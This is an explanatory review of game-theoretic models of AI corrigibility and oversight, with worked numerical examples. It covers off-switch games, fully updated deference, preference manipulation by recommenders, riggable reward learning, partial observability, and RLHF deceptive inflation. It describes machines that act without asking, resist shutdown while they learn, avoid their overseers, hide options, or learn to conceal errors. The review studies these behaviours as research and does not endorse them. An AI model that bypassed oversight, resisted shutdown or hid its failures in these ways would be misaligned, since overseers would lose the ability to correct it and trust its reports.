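When Rob faces the same decision repeatedly, asking Alice the first time becomes more valuable and asking again becomes worthless. Suppose he has to decide 100 times whether to book the same hotel, and he starts out believing that each stay is worth between −40 and 60. Alice's taste doesn't change, and she always answers correctly.

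| Rob's policy | Expected total if a question costs 1 |
|---|---|
| Book every time without asking | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |
| Ask once, then follow that answer | 100 × 18 − 1 = 1,799 |
| Ask every time | 100 × 18 − 100 = 1,700 |

If asking questions carried no penalty, the last two policies would tie. Any penalty, however small, makes it best to stop asking after the first answer.

Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would demand so much attention as to be practically useless. The best policy in their game therefore sometimes takes an action of uncertain value without giving the human a chance to stop it. In the off-switch game, this counts as bypassing her. But a machine following this policy would still shut off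 if she told it to, so they leave open whether to call it corrigible.

The cost of a question also determines how much danger the machine will accept without asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that has detected a failing shelf bracket. Lifting the item above it would probably topple the stack, which one type of operator would value at −840. The robot doesn't know whether its own operator is of this type, and asking costs 100. Even if she is sure to take the question as a warning, asking is worthwhile only if the chance that she would object is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. At 10 per cent, asking would prevent an expected loss of only 84, so the robot goes ahead with a lift it knows is dangerous.

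### Do these machines fail cautiously?

Freedman and Gleave are also hopeful that corrigibility may "fail gracefully". They say that the incorrigible machines in their examples typically pause for more information or fall back on fairly cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that made the human order a shutdown. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and working out how much disobedience is compatible with safety.

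This is true of the 100-round example, in which the machine never performs a. But it depends on the machine trusting her refusal. Suppose instead that the human answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and that the machine starts out 95 per cent sure that a is worth 1 and otherwise expects it to be worth −1. After a refusal, its probability that a is good is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

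The action is then worth about 0.36 in the current round, while skipping the round is worth 0, so the machine does what she has just refused, even if it plans to ask her again later. Any machine that started out more than 90 per cent sure of a would do the same.

A cost for asking also undermines the claim, because a machine that doesn't ask never receives a refusal and so can't respond to one with caution. Tong's robot doesn't pause when the chance of an objection is below the threshold.

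Even a pause is safe only if an idle machine does no harm. In Freedman and Gleave's game, skipping a round is worth 0, the same as being off. But if the human wants the machine off because it has been hacked or is leaking data, a machine that ignores the order and waits for further instructions has not failed gracefully. The evidence for graceful failure therefore covers machines that have a sound model of a reliable human, can ask questions at little penalty, and can wait without doing harm. Carey's faulty machine lacked such a model.

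### Fully updated deference

Rob stopped asking because he had learned all he needed to know from Alice's first answer. A machine that learns in other ways can learn all it needs to know without ever having deferred. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers because it is uncertain what people want, so it stops deferring once it has learned all it can.

The boundary that Agrawal and colleagues derived shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the machine's estimate of U has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation σ of 10, and the human's noise parameter β is 2. The machine defers because the mean is below the limit of σ²/(2β) = 10²/(2 × 2) = 25. If learning reduces σ to 5 and leaves the mean at 10, the limit falls to 6.25 and the machine acts alone. Two independent observations of U, each with a standard deviation of 10, would be enough to end deference,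 because they would reduce σ to about 5.8 and the limit to about 8.3.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the problem as MIRI's reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. The argument also gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Suppose the machine thinks people have one of three equally likely goals. It can score 10 if it pursues the right goal and 0 otherwise. If it shuts down, people will pursue their goal themselves and score 5.

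- Acting on its best guess is worth 10/3, or about 3.3.
- Shutting down is worth 5.
- Staying on, watching people until it knows their goal and then acting is worth 10, minus anything lost while it watches.

If the machine had only the first two options, it would be willing to shut down. The third gives it a reason to keep running even while it is still uncertain about the goal. A designer could try to remove this option by making the machine believe that it can't learn the goal from people's behaviour. But then it would also learn nothing about the goal from an order to shut down, and it would lose its reason to obey.

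Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this when they warned about machines with a second source of information. In the original hotel example, deferring to Alice is worth 17.48 if 2 per cent of her answers are misleading. If Rob could instead use her past reviews to find out whether she would like the hotel, and these were misleading only 1 per cent of the time, following them would be worth 17.74. Rob would then do better to read the reviews and keep Alice away from the switch, because her answers matter to him only as information.

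The problem is serious when all three goals the machine considers are wrong. It then takes every correction as evidence for one of them and becomes confident in a goal that nobody has. Astral Codex Ten's version is a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour, which resembles the drugging machine of Soares and colleagues. One reply is that resistance harms no one if the machine's beliefs are sound. If one of the three goals is right, people get 10 from the machine that stays on and 5 from the one that shuts down, so they should be glad that it resisted.

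Fully updated deference is therefore dangerous mainly when the machine's model is misspecified. If the off switch works only until the machine has finished learning, it gives people little protection against a wrong prior.

*The Veto Variable* examines machines that treat their goal as settled. The possibility that people will override such a machine is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, unless the goal itself depends on those people's continued welfare. But the argument excludes machines that expect an override to correct mistakes in how they pursue the goal. Even a machine that knows a person's utility function exactly can make such mistakes. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it may lack a fact that she has and choose something that she knows to be disastrous. The machine can therefore still be uncertain about U after learning her preferences.

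Changing preferences would also renew the machine's uncertainty. Suppose the machine with σ = 5 believes that U changes randomly each round, with a standard deviation of 3. Without new information, its limit rises to 8.5 after one round and 10.75 after two. The second limit is above its mean of 10, so it defers again. This works if preferences change independently of the machine. A machine that can influence them can also raise its payoff by changing what people want.

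### When the machine can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model changing preferences by giving a person several "cognitive states", which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, so an action may be good by the standards of one state and bad by those of another. The machine's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the outside world.

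In the main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and values a round at −100 if the system shows him them and at 10 if it does nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values a round at 100 if the system shows him more and at −100 if it does nothing. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state.

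A system built on the assumption that preferences are fixed simply adds up Bob's ratings as they arrive. If it shows him conspiracy theories in every round, it receives −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one. Over H rounds this comes to 100H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so showing them is better whenever the game lasts more than two rounds. A model that keeps track of whose ratings these are gives a different picture. For ten rounds, the totals are:

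| Policy | Bob's ratings at the time | Ratings by the original Bob | Ratings by Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always show them | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The second policy scores higher under the fixed-preference model, by 800 to 100. Carroll and colleagues propose a test that rules it out. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Under Bob's original reward function, the second policy scores −1,000 and doing nothing scores 100, so the policy fails.

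An off switch would protect Bob only if he could use it early enough. He would refuse if the system asked him before showing him anything, but if it asked only after the first round, he would approve every time because of the influence he was supposed to be judging.

One could object that the original Bob should have rated the first exposure much lower than −100 if he cared about its lasting effects. But if he could lower his rating to block the influence, the later Bob could raise his own to restore it, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting. Adding their ratings also assumes that ratings from two different selves are comparable, which philosophers dispute.

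The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers to model Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana but the earlier Bob, although the two models are identical. The formal model leaves out whatever separates the cases, such as whether the influence was legitimate, so no rule based on the model alone can give the intuitive answer in both.

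Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts without conspiracy beliefs. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and would push him back if he changed his mind. Scoring everything by his final preferences gives the system an incentive to manipulate him even in a single round. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, where people rate an answer after reading it and a language model may gain by flattering them.

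Having the system plan fewer rounds ahead removes its incentive to influence Bob, since the influence benefits it only from the third round. But this can create other incentives. A system that plans only one round ahead will choose clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the user's trust later.

The test of unambiguous desirability avoids these harms, but often by allowing only inaction, as it does for both Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system already knows every reward function and how each one changes, so better learning would not remove the conflict. Their simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

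### Learning the reward while acting on it

A machine can also influence how it learns its goal, even if nobody's preferences change. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks first for advice. The mother will say "banker", and the father will say "doctor". Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1.

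A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother, even if asking her carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child accepts a loss by both careers' standards to be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning "riggable" because the agent's choices change which reward function it should expect to end up with.

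Even if the agent can't shift the odds, it may be able to corrupt the result. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent now gains by losing, which is much easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, "uninfluenceable" learning, in which the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter.

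They also trained agents in a small grid world with the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent could predict this, but its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked a parent. The agent learned to avoid both parents and go straight for the money. It scored this at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward function, it earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

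This is the opposite of the off-switch game, where a human's answer can't make the machine expect to do worse. Good's theorem on free information assumes that an agent uses evidence to learn about a payoff that is already fixed. In the grid world, the answer determines which payoff counts, so the agent can gain by not hearing it. A machine that learns this way might avoid its overseer even if she never made a mistake and her time cost nothing.

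Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the goal to a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes down and puts in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the note itself. That incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximise what the person would have written if nobody had switched it on, because forging a note gives it no information about what the person would have written. In the grid world, the agent with the counterfactual goal pursued the career that the mother would name if asked. When both parents would say "doctor", it went straight to the stethoscope.

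The repair can make the agent walk further. When the parents' answers were independent and equally likely to be either career, the repaired agent had to go to the mother, who was further away than the father, and it earned 5.0 on average. The ordinary agent asked the father and expected 5.2, but it earned only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer.

A bigger drawback is that designers have to decide much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But an overseer who discovers a mistake in the machine's goal would want to modify the process while it runs.

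The counterfactual goal also resembles one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues tested, which scores outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the machine. This objective fails in their example of Derek, who has always wanted to be a poet but would never become one if left alone. Under those preferences, the machine should push him to become a poet. Once he does, he dislikes it and rates every further round at −10, but the machine keeps encouraging him because, without its influence, he would still want to be a poet.

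## When the machine and the human know different things

In most of the games so far, the machine is unsure what the human wants, but the human knows everything that matters. In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, for example, only the human has private information. Real overseers often lack relevant information. A machine that has read a whole codebase has information its supervisor doesn't, though the supervisor may also have some of her own. Even if she reasons perfectly, she can give the wrong answer because of what she doesn't know.

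### Two partial views

Garber and colleagues built the partially observable off-switch game to study this situation. The game starts with a randomly chosen state, which covers everything that affects the payoff, including the human's preferences. Each player receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state. The rest follows the original off-switch game, and both players know the rules and the probabilities.

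In an optimal policy pair, the human and the machine each act only on their own observation, and no other such pair has a higher expected payoff. In the original game, the human knew U, so her best answer didn't depend on when the machine asked. Here her best answer can depend on that, so the two policies have to be chosen together.

### The File Deletion game

In Garber and colleagues' main example, the human wants to delete some files, and the machine has code that would do it. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The code is either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. She knows the version, and the machine knows the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

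| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the machine always asks. On version 1.0, she expects the code to be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the pair earn (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

The human and the machine do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused. This is the optimal policy pair, so under optimal play the machine does not always consult the human, even if she is perfectly rational.

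If the code is legacy, she refuses it when it is worth 3 and approves it when it is worth −1. Asking is therefore worth −0.5 to the machine and running the code without asking is worth 1, so Δ = −1.5. The covariance between her answer and U is −1. It can't be negative for a rational human who knows U, so this case never arises in the original theorem. If the code is modern, asking is worth 2.5 and both alternatives are worth 0, so the machine has a strong reason to ask.

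### When one player knows more

If one player has all the relevant information the other has, that player can make every decision without loss, because it can work out anything the other would have contributed. Garber and colleagues proved that if the machine's observation adds nothing to the human's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine always asks the human. If the human's observation adds nothing to the machine's, there is an optimal pair in which it never asks.

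The original theorem holds even if neither player knows the full state, as long as the human knows at least as much about U as the machine does. If neither of them knows whether a drug has side effects, the machine still loses nothing by asking her. But a machine that has learned everything she knows, including her preferences, has no reason to ask, which is again the problem of fully updated deference.

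These two extremes suggest that a machine will ask more often as its overseer learns more. Garber and colleagues found that this is false.

### Telling the human more

In a second version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| Her version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
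| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that she sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The machine's best policy is always to ask, and the pair earn (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. She still refuses on 1.0, but on 1.1 the code is worth 1/2 on average, so she approves. If the machine always asked, the pair would earn (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. They earn 8/6, or 4/3, if it runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. Giving her more information therefore raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3 and makes the machine ask half as often.

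With the extra digit, the pair can run the code in every state except the one worth −5. When the human saw only the first digit, neither player could tell 1.0 from 1.1, so they couldn't avoid the −5 on 1.0 without also giving up the 3 on 1.1. Now they can, but only if she refuses on 1.0. That refusal would also block type A on 1.0, which is worth 1, so the machine has to run type A without asking.

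More information always gives the players more sets of states to choose from. The best new set may require more questions or fewer, and the theory gives no reason to expect more.

### Telling the machine less

For the same reason, limiting what the machine knows can make it ask less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, a machine can offer to fix the bugs in a program. The programmer is a novice or an expert, and the program has few, some or many bugs, with all six combinations equally likely:

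| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

A machine that sees the number of bugs asks the human first when there are few or some, and fixes them without asking when there are many. When asked, a novice approves and an expert refuses, so the code changes exactly when the change helps, and the average payoff is 11/6. If the machine can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. It then makes an unwanted change when the human is an expert and there are some bugs, and the average payoff falls to 5/3. A designer who restricted the machine's view to make it more deferential would make it less deferential and lower the payoff.

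### Adding messages

In the File Deletion game, the machine could tell the human which type of code it has. She would then approve only when the code works, and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, if the machine can send the human its whole observation, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always asks, and if she can send the machine hers, there is one in which it never asks.

A limited channel can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues describe a machine that can observe three cases, two of them rare with high stakes. With no messages, it always asks. With a choice of two messages, it asks only in the rare cases, uses one message for each, and acts alone in the common case. If it asked in all three, two cases would have to share a message and the human would sometimes confuse them. With three messages, it can always ask again. If the rare cases together have a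 probability of 1 per cent, allowing two messages instead of none cuts the share of decisions on which it asks from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. (The printed example gives a tie between the two policies, but raising one payoff slightly restores the result.)

Taking messages away from the human can also reduce deference. In an example where she can send one of two messages, the machine asks her in 40 per cent of cases and earns 1.3 on average. Without her message, it asks in 20 per cent of cases and earns 1. In the cases where it no longer asks, it switches itself off, so it does not bypass her more often. Garber and colleagues' measure counts only how often the machine waits, but a designer would also want to know what it does when it does not wait.

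In all these examples, more information or more messages can't lower the payoff of an optimal pair, because the players could ignore them. This extends the theorem on free information to two players, but it depends on the players sharing a payoff. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds an attacker to the game. Even a competent, informed AI that shares the defender's goal can then leave the defender worse off, because the attacker anticipates the AI's help and changes strategy.

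### A question as a warning

A machine that asks the human only in certain cases reveals information by asking. In the optimal policy pair for the File Deletion game, a question means that the code is modern. The human would give the same answers even if she didn't notice this. Garber and colleagues show that the surprising results remain even when the human draws no conclusions from being asked. Giving her more information, or giving the machine less, can still make the machine defer to her less.

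In Tong's warehouse example, whether the operator takes the question as a warning decides the outcome. The robot knows about the failing shelf bracket, but the operator gives it only a 30 per cent chance. A safe lift is worth 430 to her and an unsafe one −840, so before hearing from the robot she values the lift at

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

If she treats a question as routine, she allows the lift. The robot expects this, so it goes ahead rather than spend 100 on asking. She would refuse only if she thought the chance of danger was above 430/1,270, or about 34 per cent.

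If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she refuses as soon as it asks. The robot assigns a 50 per cent probability to her being the type who would object, so asking in a dangerous case gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Tong calls the range of beliefs where this shared understanding would prevent harm a "slab" of avoidable harm.

Over many rounds, the operator may learn about the danger from accidents, since an unsafe lift topples the stack or drops the item 90 per cent of the time. If the later rounds matter enough, it is also worthwhile for the robot to ask once when it expects her to ignore the question, so that she takes the next one seriously. Both remedies allow at least one dangerous lift, so it is better to establish beforehand what a question means. That would be harder with an assistant that asks about every mug and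 cushion, because its questions would not signal danger.

### Is the best policy a problem?

An obvious objection to Garber and colleagues' results is that the machine bypasses the human only when doing so raises her payoff. If it runs legacy code without asking and she gains 3/4 on average, she seems to have lost nothing.

They reply that understanding when machines avoid shutdown is useful, whether or not shutdown would be good. They also point out that the model's payoff may leave out part of what she wants. Many formal payoff functions can't express complex preferences, so a policy that maximises the payoff may not be the one she would choose.

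The second reply is stronger, and the File Deletion game shows how much it can matter. Suppose legacy code on version 1.0 also deletes files she wanted to keep, so running it is worth −3 to her, but the machine's table still lists 3. If the machine always asked, she would refuse on version 1.0 and they would earn 1, as before. Running legacy code without asking instead earns (−3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1/4. The machine therefore lowers her payoff by 3/4 compared with asking, when it expected to raise it by the same amount. But the harm comes from the wrong entry in the table, which is the misspecification that Carey studied. Private information gives the machine a new reason to act without asking her, which can leave such an error uncorrected.

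Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are "natural", meaning that similar cases arise often in the real world. The examples prove that more information can reduce deference, but not that it usually does. The File Deletion example also depends on a very narrow interface, since one word about the type of code would make it optimal to ask every time. A machine that knows far more than its overseer may not be able to fix the problem so easily. Tong's operator, for example, has no background in robotics and can't check the robot's sensor readings. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when to use limited human oversight, describes Garber and colleagues' finding as directly relevant where machines are more capable than their overseers.

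The best policies are also hard to compute. Deciding whether any policy pair in this game reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Real players may therefore not find the optimal pair, and the theorems don't cover what they would do instead.

### Hiding information to help

The machine may also be able to control what the human sees. A human who ignores the meaning of a question can do worse with more information, which gives even a helpful machine a reason to hide some of it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. An action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the immediate reward but given the human more information.

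In one example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software platform for graphics processors. Only some versions work with her other software. The machine has this information but can convey it only by removing versions from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions so that she can pick any that remain.

Whether this counts as withholding information depends on what she knows. The shorter list is less informative than the full one if she knows only that some versions are missing, but if she knows the machine's policy, she can also infer which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that some optimal policy pair always exists in which the machine's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, provided she knows that policy. The machine also doesn't need to take individual interfering actions if it has no private information or can send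 her everything it knows. They caution that real messages take time and that people may not understand them.

The assistant may also interfere to learn her preferences. Suppose she chooses between two computers on a network, both optimised for ordinary processors. Her choice reveals nothing about whether she prefers computers built for graphics processors, which matters for a later decision. The assistant can find out by making one of the two look as if it were built for graphics processors. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she is willing to use her choice as a coded message.

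Human error provides a third reason. Suppose a human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, whose average value is 4. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she earns an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she errs more often when the better setting is worth 1, and this loses more than she gains by erring less often when it is worth 7. The result depends on noisy rationality, under which she can err even when she knows which setting is better.

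Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, where the human and the machine could each see attributes that the other couldn't. When the machine had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. When it knew more, it did better to hide more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also made the human's knowledge of it useless. If the human chose almost at random, the machine did best to hide four of the five products, which left her only the one it had chosen.

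All these machines share the human's payoff exactly and interfere for her benefit. If the assistant in the CUDA example were wrong about which versions work, it would remove a good option and the evidence she needed to notice the mistake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that machines should disclose any interference and let users override it.

### Raters who see only part

When people train a machine by rating its behaviour, a partial view can teach it to look good at the expense of doing well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed RLHF with raters who see only part of what the machine did. After seeing an observation o, such a rater gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s | o), and judges the behaviour by its apparent value:

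Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the true value of s to her, and the sum runs over all possible courses of events. Standard RLHF assumes she sees everything, so it trains the machine to maximise this apparent value instead of G.

Suppose a machine installs software and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −4, and a failure with the message hidden −6, because the fault is harder to find. Not trying is worth 0. Leaving errors visible is worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1 on average, while hiding them is worth (6 − 6)/2 = 0. When the message is hidden, the rater sees an empty log. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the log hides a failure, and otherwise assumes that the machine didn't try, she values the empty log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (6 − 0.6)/2 = 2.7, so RLHF teaches the machine to hide them. The machine would learn to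 leave errors visible only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation": the machine looks better because the rater overestimates it more. The opposite problem is "overjustification", in which the machine gives up real value to stop her underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may assume the machine did nothing, so it learns to produce long logs she would rather not read. They proved that when observations are deterministic and no policy that looks best is actually best, training must produce at least one of these faults.

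The opposite behaviour can occur in an assistance game. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which gets her 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal machine turns logging on. The machine benefits from an accurate log because it shares her actual payoff, whereas a machine trained by RLHF is rewarded according to her impression of the outcome.

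Telling the learning algorithm what the rater believes helps only in some cases. Successful installations look the same to her whether or not the machine was set to hide errors, so her ratings depend only on the average of the values she gives the two cases, weighted by her beliefs. More ratings can't separate the two values. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity of this kind, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

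Real raters don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment by other researchers, raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could attribute their approval to the grasp they thought they saw instead of to what the hand had done.

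The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the observations cover, in a linear sense, every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré show that the algorithm doesn't need her exact beliefs if it has a model that is flexible enough to represent them and leaves no ambiguity. They propose building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they have not tested this. Meeting one requirement also makes the other harder to meet, because a more flexible model can represent more raters but needs more varied observations to determine what any one of them wants.

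## When several machines act at once

In the oversight games so far, only one machine could act, so nothing happened while it waited for an answer. A second machine may act in the meantime and change what the first machine's action is worth. Agrawal and colleagues extended the off-switch game to find out whether machines that defer when alone also defer when together.

### Two machines and one human

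In the two-machine version, each machine controls one action and has the usual three moves: act, defer or switch itself off. They choose at the same time and can't communicate. The outcome is worth u₁ to the human if only machine 1's action goes ahead, u₂ if only machine 2's does, and 0 if neither does. If both go ahead, it is worth f(u₁, u₂), where f is a composition function that gives the value of joint action from the values of the single actions. Depending on f, the two actions can help each other, duplicate each other or interfere with each other.

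The machines and the human all receive the same payoff, but each machine has its own beliefs about u₁ and u₂ and knows what the other believes. The human sees the true values and decides only for the machines that defer. If both defer, she chooses among both actions, either one alone, and neither. If machine 2 has acted and machine 1 defers, she chooses between outcomes worth f(u₁, u₂) and u₂. She is noisily rational, which means she picks an option worth v with probability proportional to e^(v/β).

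A machine's best move can now depend on what the other does. Agrawal and colleagues therefore look for Nash equilibria, combinations of moves where no player could gain by changing only its own move. They consider only pure equilibria, in which no player chooses at random.

They call a machine individually corrigible if deferring is at least as good as its other two moves when the other machine is off. This is the single-machine condition, Δ ≥ 0. A group is corrigible if all machines deferring is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, deferring is at least as good for each machine as its other moves. This standard is strict because a group fails if it has even one bad equilibrium, even if the machines would probably settle on a good one.

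### When the values add up

Suppose one machine books Alice's hotels and another orders her groceries. The value of doing both is probably close to u₁ + u₂. If the two are exactly equal, machines that are corrigible individually are also corrigible as a group, however many there are and whatever they believe. If each machine strictly prefers to defer when alone, the only pure equilibrium is for all of them to defer.

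The proof uses the weights that a noisily rational human gives to her four options:

e^((u₁+u₂)/β) + e^(u₁/β) + e^(u₂/β) + 1 = (e^(u₁/β) + 1) × (e^(u₂/β) + 1)

Because the sum factors in this way, her choice among four combinations is equivalent to two separate yes-or-no answers. She is just as likely to make a mistake about the hotel as she would be if the groceries didn't exist. Whatever machine 2 does therefore adds the same amount to the value of each of machine 1's moves, so it can't change which move is best.

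### Two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues' main example of failure is a firm with two advertising campaigns. Each machine can launch one campaign, and a marketing manager can stop any machine that defers to her. If both campaigns run, they split a fixed budget 40/60, so f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each machine is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. Its beliefs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other. The manager's β is 1.

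Each cell gives the payoff that machine 1 expects, followed by the payoff that machine 2 expects:

| | Machine 2 launches | Machine 2 defers | Machine 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Machine 1 defers | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Machine 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other machine is off, each machine expects 0.49 from deferring and 0.48 from launching, so both are individually corrigible. But machine 2 always does better by deferring than by switching itself off, so machine 1 can expect it to defer or launch, and machine 1 does better by launching in either case. Machine 2 then does better by launching too, because it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from deferring.

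The only pure equilibrium is therefore for both machines to launch, although each would expect to do much better if both deferred. Machine 1 launches because the manager might otherwise stop its campaign by mistake and leave the whole budget to campaign 2, which machine 1 expects to lose money. Machine 2 launches for the same reason, because it expects campaign 1 to lose money.

### The marginal contribution principle

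If machine 2 acts, machine 1's action changes the outcome from u₂ to f(u₁, u₂). The difference is its marginal contribution:

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

Agrawal and colleagues proved that machine 1 defers in this situation exactly when it would defer in the single-machine game about an action worth z. If beliefs about z are normally distributed, it defers exactly when the mean of z is no further from zero than the variance of z divided by 2β.

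For machine 1's campaign, z is 0.4 × (u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is therefore 0.16, and the mean exceeds it. When machine 1 acted alone, the mean was 0.48 and the limit was 0.5. Sharing the budget reduces the limit far more than the mean, because less now depends on the manager's choice and she errs more often when the stakes are low.

Both machines in the example are close to their individual limit of 0.5, but the failure doesn't require this. If the mean is m for a machine's own campaign and −m for the other machine's, it is an equilibrium for both to launch whenever m is above 0.3.

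In the additive case, z is u₁, so the condition is the same as for a machine on its own. Adding a constant c to the joint value makes z equal to u₁ + c. With σ and β both equal to 1, a machine whose u₁ has a mean of 0.4 defers when alone. If c is 0.15, the mean of z is 0.55, so the machine acts when the other one does.

Any c other than zero breaks the guarantee for some beliefs, which is why Agrawal and colleagues call their positive theorem knife-edge. A small c still leaves most beliefs unaffected. When c is 0.15, a machine with a mean from −0.5 to 0.35 defers whether it is alone or the other machine acts. But Agrawal and colleagues also report failures under many other composition functions, including maximums, minimums and weighted sums, and describe these failures as "the norm".

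### What the failure depends on

These failures all require human error. If the manager sees the true values and always picks the best option, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, because it leaves her free to choose either result. Agrawal and colleagues make this point for machines that are certain of u₁ and u₂, but the same reasoning covers any beliefs and any composition function. Adding a second machine therefore changes how much harm an overseer's errors do, but it creates no new reason to bypass a perfect overseer.

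The protection also requires that she see the true values, as Garber and colleagues showed for a single machine.

Both machines acting can be an equilibrium even when they agree about everything. In the example with a constant of 0.15, this happens if both believe that each action has a mean of 0.4.

The order of moves can change the outcome. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a machine that moves first might be able to signal that it will defer. In their advertising example, this works for only one of the two machines. If machine 1 moves first and defers, machine 2 does best to defer as well, and machine 1 prefers that result to any other it could bring about. If machine 2 moved first and deferred, machine 1 would launch. Machine 2 can foresee this, so it launches too.

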